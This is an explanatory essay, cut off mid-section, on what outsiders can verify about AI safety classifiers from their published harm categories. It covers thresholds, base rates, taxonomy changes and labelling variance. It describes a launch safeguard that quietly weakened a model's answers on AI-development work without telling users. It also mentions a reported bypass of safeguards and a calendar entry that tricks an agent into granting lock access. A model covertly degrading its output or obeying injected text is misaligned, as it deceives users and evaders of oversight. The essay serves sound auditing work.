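# What outsiders can verify about an AI safety classifier from its published harm categories

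## How a safety classifier works and what there is to verify

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, falls under a category of harm such as biological weapons, hacking or self-harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their main language models in case the main model complies with a request it should refuse. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the system may refuse the request, hand it to a less capable model (a fallback) or only record the event. Companies usually publish the taxonomy, which is the list of harm categories and any accompanying definitions. They seldom publish the classifier's training and test examples or the score at which it acts.

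An auditor, researcher or regulator checking whether such a classifier works therefore starts from a list of words. Several steps lie between a word on that list and a blocked request.

### From input to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its free classification service, reproduces the complete output for a single frame from a war film. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and it processes text in the same way. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and no more than 0.003 for any other category. Each score expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how severe the content is.

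A threshold then turns each score into a yes or a no. Here the service flags violence but not graphic violence, so the threshold for violence must be at most 0.86 and the threshold for graphic violence must be above 0.38. The guide gives neither threshold. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one contributor asked the company to return the threshold with every result, since developers could only guess at it.

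The last step is acting on the result, which OpenAI leaves to the developer. It advises treating the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets its classifiers act directly, and the resulting refusal includes no score. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a request to one of its 2026 models is flagged, the developer receives a refusal that usually names a policy area, such as "cyber", and can arrange for another Claude model to answer instead.

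Working systems are more complicated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier that rescores an answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. A later Anthropic system, tested on live traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has two stages. A detector that takes little compute screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted mix of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. It therefore has one threshold for passing traffic to the larger classifier and another for blocking, and a user sees only the effect of the second.

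Not every refusal comes from a classifier. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes classifier refusals from errors that an input check returns and from ordinary text in which the main model declines. An outsider who counts refusals without separating these cases is measuring the whole system, not just the classifier.

### The parts that fix its behaviour

Six parts determine what a classifier does: the category definitions, the labelling rules, the training examples, the underlying model, the threshold and the action. Companies usually publish the category definitions and the action.

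Published definitions vary widely in detail. OpenAI defines most categories in one sentence each. Anthropic set out four bands of use for the cyber classifiers on its June 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, ranging from prohibited to benign, with examples under each. The detail matters because attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open classifier from the start-up Astroware AI, argues that a label such as "cyber" is not enough by itself.

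Labelling rules settle borderline cases, and they are closer than the published definitions to what the classifier learns. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an earlier moderation classifier. When instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own judgement, and the resulting labels were inconsistent enough to confuse the model. The team held regular sessions on disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. In Anthropic's method, the rules are set out in a classifier constitution, a written description of allowed and disallowed content from which a language model generates the training examples. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample for chemical weapons that lists "explaining high-school chemistry" as harmless and "purifying restricted chemicals" as harmful. The rules behind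 a commercial classifier are harder to find. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the biology constitution, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The announcement explains the purpose of the rewrite but does not reproduce the rules.

The training examples are the least public part of a classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the kinds of material used, including de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic text, but gives no further detail about them. The underlying model is usually closed too, although Astroware released HaloGuard's weights, so anyone can run it.

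Thresholds deserve more attention than they get, because a company can change them quickly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small open classifier with a separate threshold for each category. Each is 0.5 by default, and an operator can change it without retraining the classifier. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each classifier it studies. One gives the best overall balance between catching harmful items and sparing harmless ones. The other is set at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier catches all the known ones, however many false alarms that causes. Either threshold is compatible with exactly the same written taxonomy.

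The action a classifier triggers is mostly visible to users. But Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that a classifier can trigger extra instructions to the main model, which steer the answer without stopping it. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards against helping to develop rival AI models were not visible to users until the company changed its mind.

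### Four rates

Four numbers describe how a classifier performs. The detection rate is the share of truly harmful items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The trigger rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly. The base rate is the share of traffic that is truly harmful, whatever the classifier does. (Many papers, *TRACE* (2026) among them, report a false-negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate.)

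Base rates can be very low. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. The table shows the self-harm rate applied to a million requests, assuming a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,600 | 999,600 |
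| Total | 1,360 | 998,640 | 1,000,000 |

The trigger rate is 0.136%, and nearly three in four flagged requests are harmless, even though the classifier makes few mistakes by either measure. Overall accuracy is useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the trigger rate is

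*t* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

An outsider who knows only the trigger rate, *t*, has one equation with three unknowns and so cannot work out the detection rate. If the classifier had caught 180 of the 400 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1,180 harmless ones, the trigger rate would still be 0.136%, but the detection rate would be half as high.

Companies themselves confuse these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues measured a "flag rate" of 0.05% over a month of Claude traffic. They defined it as the proportion of queries refused, which makes it a trigger rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The mistake matters little for estimating false positives, because harmless flags cannot outnumber all flags. If nearly all traffic is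 harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. But the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier detects harmful queries, since a classifier that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so readers can't compare that rate with the 0.05% figure.

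### Six claims an outsider might check

A company that says its classifier works may mean any of six things:

1. The classifier covers the harms on the list.
2. It catches most of the harmful items in those categories.
3. It blocks few harmless ones.
4. Its errors fall evenly across groups of people and across languages.
5. It withstands deliberate evasion.
6. It is the same today as when someone tested it.

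Even when the taxonomy is public, outsiders can misjudge a classifier's coverage if they miss exclusions in the detailed documentation. OpenAI's service checks for harassment and hate only in text. An image sent without text scores 0 in those categories, which a developer who had not read the guide could mistake for a finding that the image contains neither. According to Anthropic, its cyber classifiers do not cover fraud without a cyber element, game cheating or captcha solving, but separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics.

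A classifier that misses fewer harmful requests tends to block more benign ones, and a company may choose to do badly on one measure to do better on the other. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers deliberately block to miss fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In August it reported that its revised biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. That figure measures how often the classifier fires. On detection, Anthropic said that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no number.

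Average scores can hide errors concentrated on particular groups or languages. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues reduced the bias by adding synthetic sentences that paired the same insults with demographic groups and with random objects such as a blanket, to stop the model treating a group's name as evidence of hate. The *HaloGuard 1.0* report warns that a classifier may also learn a false link between a language and harm if its training set uses translation mainly to disguise attacks.

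Evasion has to be tested separately, because a detection rate on ordinary harmful requests does not carry over to requests that someone has reworded until they pass. Test results also go out of date when the safeguards change. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained an additional classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so any false-positive rate measured before the change no longer applies.

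The last of the six is stability, and the other five depend on it. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns developers that they may need to adjust their own cut-offs. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its cyber definitions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, observed that any score for Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on could become outdated, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

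### Knowing that a company said so

Anthropic states that it measures "low volumes of false positives" in three of its refusal categories. Any reader can confirm that Anthropic says this, but the claim itself is hard to test because Anthropic gives no figure and does not say what would count as low. To verify a claim, an outsider needs evidence that would have been different if the claim were false, and the company must not have been able to choose which evidence the outsider saw. A published statement still has some value because the company can later be held to it.

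What an outsider can verify depends on their access. With documents only, they can read what the company has chosen to publish. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them examine a model's internals, such as its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information around the model, such as training data, labelling rules, code and internal test results. How much of this access an audit needs is disputed.

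Casper and colleagues point out that someone with black-box access, who can only query a whole system, cannot study its input and output filters separately from the rest. OpenAI's moderation service is an exception, because developers query the classifier itself and get scores back. With Claude, an outsider sees a refusal and, usually, a category name.

### Why companies keep the data private

Companies have three main reasons for withholding details. The first is misuse. A training set for a biological-weapons classifier contains harmful questions and answers, and its borderline examples would show an attacker where the boundary is. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method "to preserve system security". The second is privacy. OpenAI, for example, trains its moderation model partly on what real users typed, with personal details masked. The third is commercial. Casper and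 colleagues acknowledge that leaks from an audit could expose trade secrets, but add that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires it.

These reasons justify withholding some things better than others. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold synthetic examples, which describe no real user, and Sharma and colleagues took even their harmless examples from contractors rather than customer traffic. Misuse is a strong reason to withhold the biology examples but a much weaker one to withhold examples of harassment. A company could publish a false-positive rate, the number of test items and how it chose them without revealing any user's words or how to make a weapon, and this would help a competitor very little.

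## What the published categories show when read closely

Anthropic lists its refusal categories in the developer documentation for the Claude models. In late November 2026 the list was a table of five rows, in which Anthropic defined each category in a sentence and usually added a warning:

| Category | Definition | Warning that benign work can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | "The request could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development" | Yes |
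| "bio" | "The request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods" | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | "The request could help with the development of competing AI models" | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | "The request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning" as part of its answer | No |
| "general_harms" | "The request falls under a usage-policy area" that none of the other four covers | Yes |

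A refusal can also come back without a category. The field is then null, which Anthropic calls "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder".

The first three definitions cover any request that "could" enable harm, whatever the sender intends, and Anthropic does not state how likely or serious the harm has to be. The examples are clear cases. Malware plainly belongs in the cyber category, but the examples don't settle whether a student's question about how a known virus spreads would qualify. The only guidance on such cases is the warning that harmless work can also trigger the classifier.

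The "reasoning_extraction" row has no such warning, although it may need one, because developers can have ordinary reasons for requests that trigger these refusals. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic lists common causes, including a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering and a "reasoning" field in structured output.

Anthropic defines "general_harms" as everything in its usage policy outside the four named areas. A category that broad should leave little uncovered, so the null value is puzzling. Some nulls may come from refusals by the main model itself. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published at the model's launch, tells developers that a refusal by the model carries the same stop signal as a classifier block, and that they should treat missing details as a generic refusal.

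The table uses the same five rows for six models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model based on what that model can do, so "bio" may cover more on one model than on another. The table doesn't show any such difference.

### Three versions in six months

The launch guide of 9 June 2026 named three categories: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". About a week later, Anthropic's documentation listed a fourth, "frontier_llm". By late November, a fifth had been added, "general_harms".

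Some of the wording also changed. In the launch guide, "bio" applied to "biology / life-sciences content", with lab methods and molecular mechanisms as examples. That describes most of a biology textbook. By mid-June the definition covered only requests that could enable biological harm, which excludes most textbook material. Billing for refusals changed too. In June, developers weren't charged for a refusal that arrived before any output, but by November Anthropic charged for such refusals in three of the five categories.

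Comparisons like these prove that a company's declared scope changed between two dates. The evidence is good because the company wrote both versions and anyone with dated copies can check them. But the copies don't show exactly when the scope changed, or whether the classifiers changed with the words. "general_harms" might be the name of a new classifier. It might equally be a new label for refusals that used to come back as null, or it might have arrived with one of the models that Anthropic added to the page after June, when the page covered only Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model launched with the company's standard safeguards as well as the new ones. This gives some support to the second explanation, because classifiers outside the three named areas may already have been running.

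A classifier can also change while its published definition stays the same. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August, but the "bio" row had the same wording in November as in mid-June. Smaller adjustments are even less visible. A journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was downgraded to an older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

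Anthropic restricted help with AI development from the day of launch, but a reader who had only the two June versions of the list would wrongly conclude from "frontier_llm" that the restriction began some days later.

### The safeguard that was not on the list

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed three areas where the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," the company wrote. The launch guide for developers matched the post.

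Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the pipelines and computing infrastructure that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had copied it to his blog. These safeguards, it reads, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, only less well. Anthropic named three ways of doing this:

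- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it runs
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training a small number of its parameters

The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Zvi's copy of the passage, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also includes an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

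A developer who set off this safeguard would have received what looked like an ordinary response, with no refusal and no category.

The protests started within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep the full model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. Understanding AI reported another worry, that academic researchers might no longer be able to benchmark the model. This matters for verification because someone measuring Fable 5 on AI development tasks could have recorded a deliberately weakened score as the model's real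 ability.

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic backed down and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas, and that developers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's explanation in a second post. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because outsiders can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let it launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

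Published lists may omit a company's weakest safeguards. Naming a category invites people to test it, so the company has the most reason to leave out safeguards that would do badly in tests.

The system card's changelog records the replacement on 11 June. A section on the model's welfare still refers to the first version, which involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to that section, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, while the version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress. These details suggest that the first version was actually running, and was not just a plan described too early.

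A working safeguard can therefore be missing from the list that users see, so its absence there is no evidence that it does not exist. This case is milder than outright concealment, because Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on launch day in a document that anyone could download, and readers of that longer document found it within hours. If the company had not mentioned it anywhere, they could not have found it by reading.

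### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories in six families: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each family has a general category and one or two narrower ones, such as "hate/threatening" or "self-harm/instructions".

OpenAI draws some lines more exactly than Anthropic does. Its "hate" category applies to race, religion, disability and other listed characteristics, and abuse of any other group ("for example, chess players") counts as harassment. Its "sexual" category expressly leaves out sex education. But harassment covers abuse of "any target", so a racist insult fits the definitions of both hate and harassment. OpenAI defines "illicit" as content that gives advice or instruction on illicit acts, but its example, "how to shoplift", reads more like a request for instructions. A reader can't tell whether the category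 is meant to cover requests, answers or both.

The column listing the inputs each category supports matters as much as the definitions. For example, "sexual/minors" works on text only, so a developer needs a separate classifier to check images for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI offers one to approved organisations.

A list of categories also doesn't show how well the classifier handles each one. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports a score on text for each of its thirteen categories. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds, with 1 as perfect. The "sexual" category scores 0.950, "self-harm/instructions" 0.673 and "harassment/threatening" 0.637. The measure depends partly on how common harmful items are in the test data, so a lower score need not mean the classifier is worse at that category.

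OpenAI's list has grown too. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced additional harm categories together with the new model that detects them. Readers can therefore tell that scope and behaviour changed together, which they can't tell from Anthropic's successive tables.

### The MLCommons hazards and Llama Guard

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, publishes a list of hazards for testing how chat systems respond to dangerous prompts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) names thirteen hazards and describes 43,090 test prompts, which cover only seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and hate. The other six (specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections,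 defamation and sexual content) have definitions but no tests.

The paper stated this openly and warned people not to use version 0.5 to judge any system's safety. However, a reader who saw only the thirteen names could not tell which ones had been tested. The same is true of any company's list, because a category's presence on it is no evidence that anyone has measured how well the classifier detects it.

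The next version, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), closed the gap. It cut the list to twelve hazards by moving elections into specialised advice, and it has 1,000 prompts per hazard in a practice set and another 1,000 in an official set. The AI Alliance describes a later version, 1.1, which also has twelve hazards.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of openly available safety classifiers, still uses the older list. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists fourteen categories for that model, the thirteen MLCommons hazards plus one for abuse of code interpreters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still lists Elections as a separate category. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* also names the MLCommons taxonomy as the basis for the newer Llama Guard 4. Outsiders therefore need a version number to check a claim that a classifier follows "the MLCommons taxonomy".

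Llama Guard takes its categories from a prompt, and Meta invites developers to put their own descriptions there. Meta's published list is therefore only a starting point, and two products that both run Llama Guard can enforce different rules.

MLCommons gives the most detailed definitions. For each hazard, Ghosh and colleagues describe both acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response may describe violent crime, for instance, but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. The 2024 version also had rules for overlaps, counting violence against oneself as self-harm and a violent sexual crime as sex-related. But AILuminate's annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard, not which hazard it belongs to. A system's result for "privacy" therefore measures how often it failed on privacy prompts, and some of those failures may be defamation or hate.

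Vidgen and colleagues also argue for publishing definitions while hiding the test prompts, which is close to what AI companies do with their classifiers. If developers know the hazards but not the prompts, they have to make the whole system safer and cannot simply tune it to a known test. They concede that secrecy may reduce trust. MLCommons took this approach with AILuminate, whose official prompts are confidential. The argument is stronger for MLCommons than for a company with a secret test set, because the company is testing its own system. MLCommons is a consortium that tests other organizations' systems, although many of its contributors work for AI developers.

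### Comparing the lists

Set side by side, the three lists have surprisingly little in common.

| Subject | Anthropic's refusal table | OpenAI moderation | MLCommons, twelve hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Own category | No category of its own | An example under nonviolent crimes |
| Biological weapons | Within "bio" | No category of its own | An example under indiscriminate weapons |
| Self-harm | Not named | Three categories | One category |
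| Hate | Not named | Two categories | One category |
| Defamation | Not named | Not named | One category |
| Building rival AI models | Own category | Not named | Not named |
| Extracting a model's reasoning | Own category | Not named | Not named |

The two lists serve different purposes, so the gaps don't show how much each organisation cares about a subject. OpenAI's list describes a tool that developers use to screen content in their own applications. Anthropic's table explains refusals on particular models, and its "general_harms" category may cover several of the subjects marked as not named. Anthropic might also leave self-harm mostly to the main model's training. A regulator could reasonably use the gaps to ask OpenAI whether a request for malware counts as "illicit", or to ask Anthropic which classifier, if any, handles hate.

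The lists classify different things. Anthropic's definitions apply to requests, OpenAI's to content of any origin, and MLCommons' to responses. If a user asks how nerve gas works and a model answers with a paragraph of history, the result under Anthropic's definition depends on whether the question could enable harm. Under the MLCommons definition, only the answer counts, and a historical description is acceptable. Two classifiers could therefore disagree about this exchange even if both correctly followed their published definitions.

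### Where one company's documents disagree

Anthropic also describes the same safeguards for ordinary users in a help-centre article, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The article differs from the developer table in ways that matter to an auditor.

Biology is the most important case. In the table, the category covers biological harm, and beneficial work "can also trigger" it, which sounds like a side effect. In the help article, the classifier is supposed to catch a large fraction of the biology queries that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for good or harm), including virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic calls its blocking safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. If the classifier blocks a chemist who is working on a new antibiotic, that looks like an error under the table's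 definition but is intended under the help article's description. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for this category without first choosing between the two, and the choice could change the rate a great deal.

Chemistry hardly appears in the table. The system card lists it as a subject that triggers the new classifiers, and the help article explains which model takes over blocked chemistry requests. A developer with only the table would have to guess that chemistry comes under "bio".

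The documents also give different reasons for "frontier_llm". The table refers to competing models and Anthropic's commercial terms. The system card also mentions those terms, but mainly emphasizes the risk that Claude might speed up AI development elsewhere without matching safeguards. These reasons cover different people. A university group that builds training infrastructure and sells nothing is hardly a competitor, but it could still speed up AI development. The help article partly settles who is covered, because it lists tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and chip design, without saying who does them.

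The table and the help article also differ on what the classifiers examine. All five definitions in the table begin with "The request", but according to the help article, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. An outside tester who wants to know why a harmless question was blocked has to look at the whole conversation and whatever was attached to it.

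Other differences are smaller. The help article uses the term "distillation" where the table has "reasoning_extraction". It covers Claude Fable 5.2, which the developer page does not list, and it has no equivalent of "general_harms". The two pages also make different claims about false positives. The developer page refers to low "volumes" in the three categories that Anthropic charges for, and the help article refers to the lowest "rates".

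Different teams probably wrote these pages at different times and for different readers, so the discrepancies don't show bad faith. But an outsider can find them just by reading carefully, and can then ask the company a precise question about each one.

### What the wording commits a company to

The definitions in Anthropic's table are a weak standard for judging a classifier's accuracy, because hardly any observation could contradict them. The table warns that benign work may be blocked, so blocking a harmless request is consistent with it. Letting a harmful request through is also consistent, because the table explains what a refusal means but does not guarantee that harmful requests will be refused.

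Anthropic's statements about procedure are easier to verify. Anthropic says that when another model takes over, the response names the model that answered, and that reasoning-extraction refusals have no recommended fallback. A developer can check both claims as soon as a refusal arrives, and a single counterexample would show a fault.

The firmest commitment came out of the June episode. Anthropic told users about fallbacks for AI development requests, "You will see this every time it happens." Outsiders would struggle to catch a breach, because a quietly weakened answer looks like any other weak answer. But while the company's published policy on 9 June allowed such answers, they would now break a public promise, which an employee, an invited tester or a regulator could cite if they found one.

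## Why the same categories can produce different classifiers

Many different classifiers can fit one published category. If two of them make different decisions, an outsider who has only the published categories can't tell which one the company runs. In statistical terms, the classifier's behaviour is "unidentified", meaning that the available evidence would look the same whichever classifier the company used.

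In a hypothetical example, a company announces that its biology classifier covers "requests that could enable biological harm". The company tests the classifier at two thresholds on 100 harmful biology questions and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions flagged, of 100 | 98 | 70 |
| Harmless questions flagged, of 1,000 | 400 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 98% | 70% |
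| False-positive rate | 40% | 1% |
| Share of flagged questions that are harmful | 20% | 88% |

At the low threshold, the classifier blocks nearly every harmful question, but also 40% of a biology student's harmless ones. At the high threshold, it rarely blocks the student, but it misses 30% of the questions from someone planning an attack. The company could use either threshold without changing its announcement.

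The table also assumes that everyone agrees which questions are harmful. Suppose a stricter reader decides that 350 of the 1,000 harmless questions, on subjects such as growing viruses for vaccines, could enable harm. Suppose also that the low threshold flags all 350, and that the high threshold flags 10 of them, the same 10 it wrongly flagged before. Although neither classifier has changed, the low-threshold version now catches 448 of 450 harmful questions and wrongly flags only 50 of 650 harmless ones. The high-threshold version catches 80 of the 450, so its detection rate falls from 70% to 18%. Anthropic's "bio" category has this problem because the company's own pages differ on whether dual-use biology is the target.

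To turn a published harm definition into a working classifier, a company has to interpret the definition, label examples, choose which ones to train on, train a model and set a threshold. Researchers have measured how much the outcome can vary at each step.

### Interpreting the definition

Researchers can easily study how language models interpret a written policy when judging content, because they can change only the policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this with four small commercial models. Each model read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

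In one test, researchers loosened a policy's wording, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", without changing the risks it covered. This changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and all but one of the 398 changes were from unsafe to safe. The wording on how serious a violation must be can therefore decide most verdicts, and Anthropic's phrase "could enable" doesn't specify a level of seriousness.

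In another test, Weng and colleagues had a language model reword the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that the obligations, scope, exceptions and threshold were intact. They then subtracted each model's noise, the rate at which it changed its answer when given the identical prompt again. After that correction, rewording changed between 1.1% of verdicts (GPT-5.4-mini, not statistically significant) and 7.6% (Gemini 3 Flash). Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no effect beyond its own noise, so better models may be less prone to this problem.

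In the paper's results, real changes to the policy moved several times as many verdicts as cosmetic changes did. This better supports the conclusion that the judge models follow the policy, with some noise, than the paper's conclusion that they respond to both kinds of change "with comparable strength".

Results from smaller and older models can vary much more with small changes to the prompt. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a test on XSTest, a dataset with many harmless questions that sound dangerous. Rewording the instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate from 97% to 49%, but changed the rates of two other models by three points or less. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" brought Llama's rate down to 33%. On a separate ethics test, the same swap raised Gemma-2-9B's share of missed violations from 6% to 46%.

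A model may also keep enforcing rules that are not in its policy. *LPG* (2026) took items that broke a policy and deleted the broken rule, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety classifier, switched in only 36%. In the remaining cases, the models still flagged content that the policy no longer prohibited, presumably because of what they had learned in training.

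Companies increasingly use language models to write or label the training data for classifiers. Any quirks in how those models interpret a policy can pass into the classifier, even though most commercial classifiers don't take a policy as input each time they run.

### Labellers who disagree

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, pooled 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. The datasets used different names for similar harms, and some marked items only as safe or unsafe. The team therefore had three language models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, independently relabel every conversation using a single list of fifteen categories.

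All three gave the same answer for 20,133 conversations. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human annotators, who worked from strict definitions and standard examples.

The 38% overstates how often the models disagreed about whether something was harmful, because to count as agreeing they also had to choose exactly the same categories. More than a third of the unsafe conversations belonged to several categories. For example, the annotators chose agent safety, cyberattack and unethical behaviour for a calendar entry that tricks an AI agent into giving a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. Still, a company that used only one of the three models would have ended up with a different training set depending on which it chose, even with the same fifteen definitions.

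People disagree as well. Weng and colleagues used the safety records from a dataset called ASSEBench, which gives each record a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differed for about 10% of the records, which the researchers counted as ambiguous. They deliberately included a much larger share of ambiguous records in their own sample, which may help explain why the four language models often disagreed. Given the same policy, any two of the models agreed on between 63% and 88% of the records.

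### From a constitution to training examples

Anthropic addresses inconsistent labelling by generating the examples from written rules, called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published the complete constitution for their January 2025 chemical-weapons classifier. The harmful part covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical in Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways around export controls and supplier checks.

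The harmless part is longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking and soap, but also building a bomb, planning a school shooting and counterfeiting money, because "harmless" here means only that this classifier isn't meant to detect the subject.

The constitution becomes a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model trained to help without refusing writes questions that span the listed topics, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
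2. The researchers multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. They add a pool of ordinary harmless questions and answers.
4. They train a language model on the whole collection to predict whether a request or answer is harmful.

The first step involves a lot of interpretation. The phrase "purifying restricted chemicals" doesn't specify how technical a question is, who might ask it or how openly, so the generating model has to supply those details.

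Classifiers built from the same harm categories can perform very differently if they are trained on different examples. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the same harmful list with and without examples generated from the harmless list. Both versions also had the pool of ordinary harmless material. Including the generated harmless examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking too much of it, and so catches more attacks.

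The starting model also affects how well a classifier performs. With the same data and settings, classifiers built on a raw version of Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than those built on versions already trained as assistants. The researchers suspect that assistant training instills a standard of harm that conflicts with the constitution, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same method in 2026, with one constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared a separate classifier model with a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. They trained both on the same pool of generated examples and set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The two were almost equally good at stopping a set of recorded attacks, but their scores ranked the attacks differently.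 The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a difference a chemist would have noticed.

### Training the same model again

Training also involves chance, because some of a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples depend on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured the seed's effect on toxic speech classifiers by training one model 40 times on the same labelled data, changing only the seed. They discarded five versions that did clearly worse than a published reference model and ran the other 35 on four public datasets.

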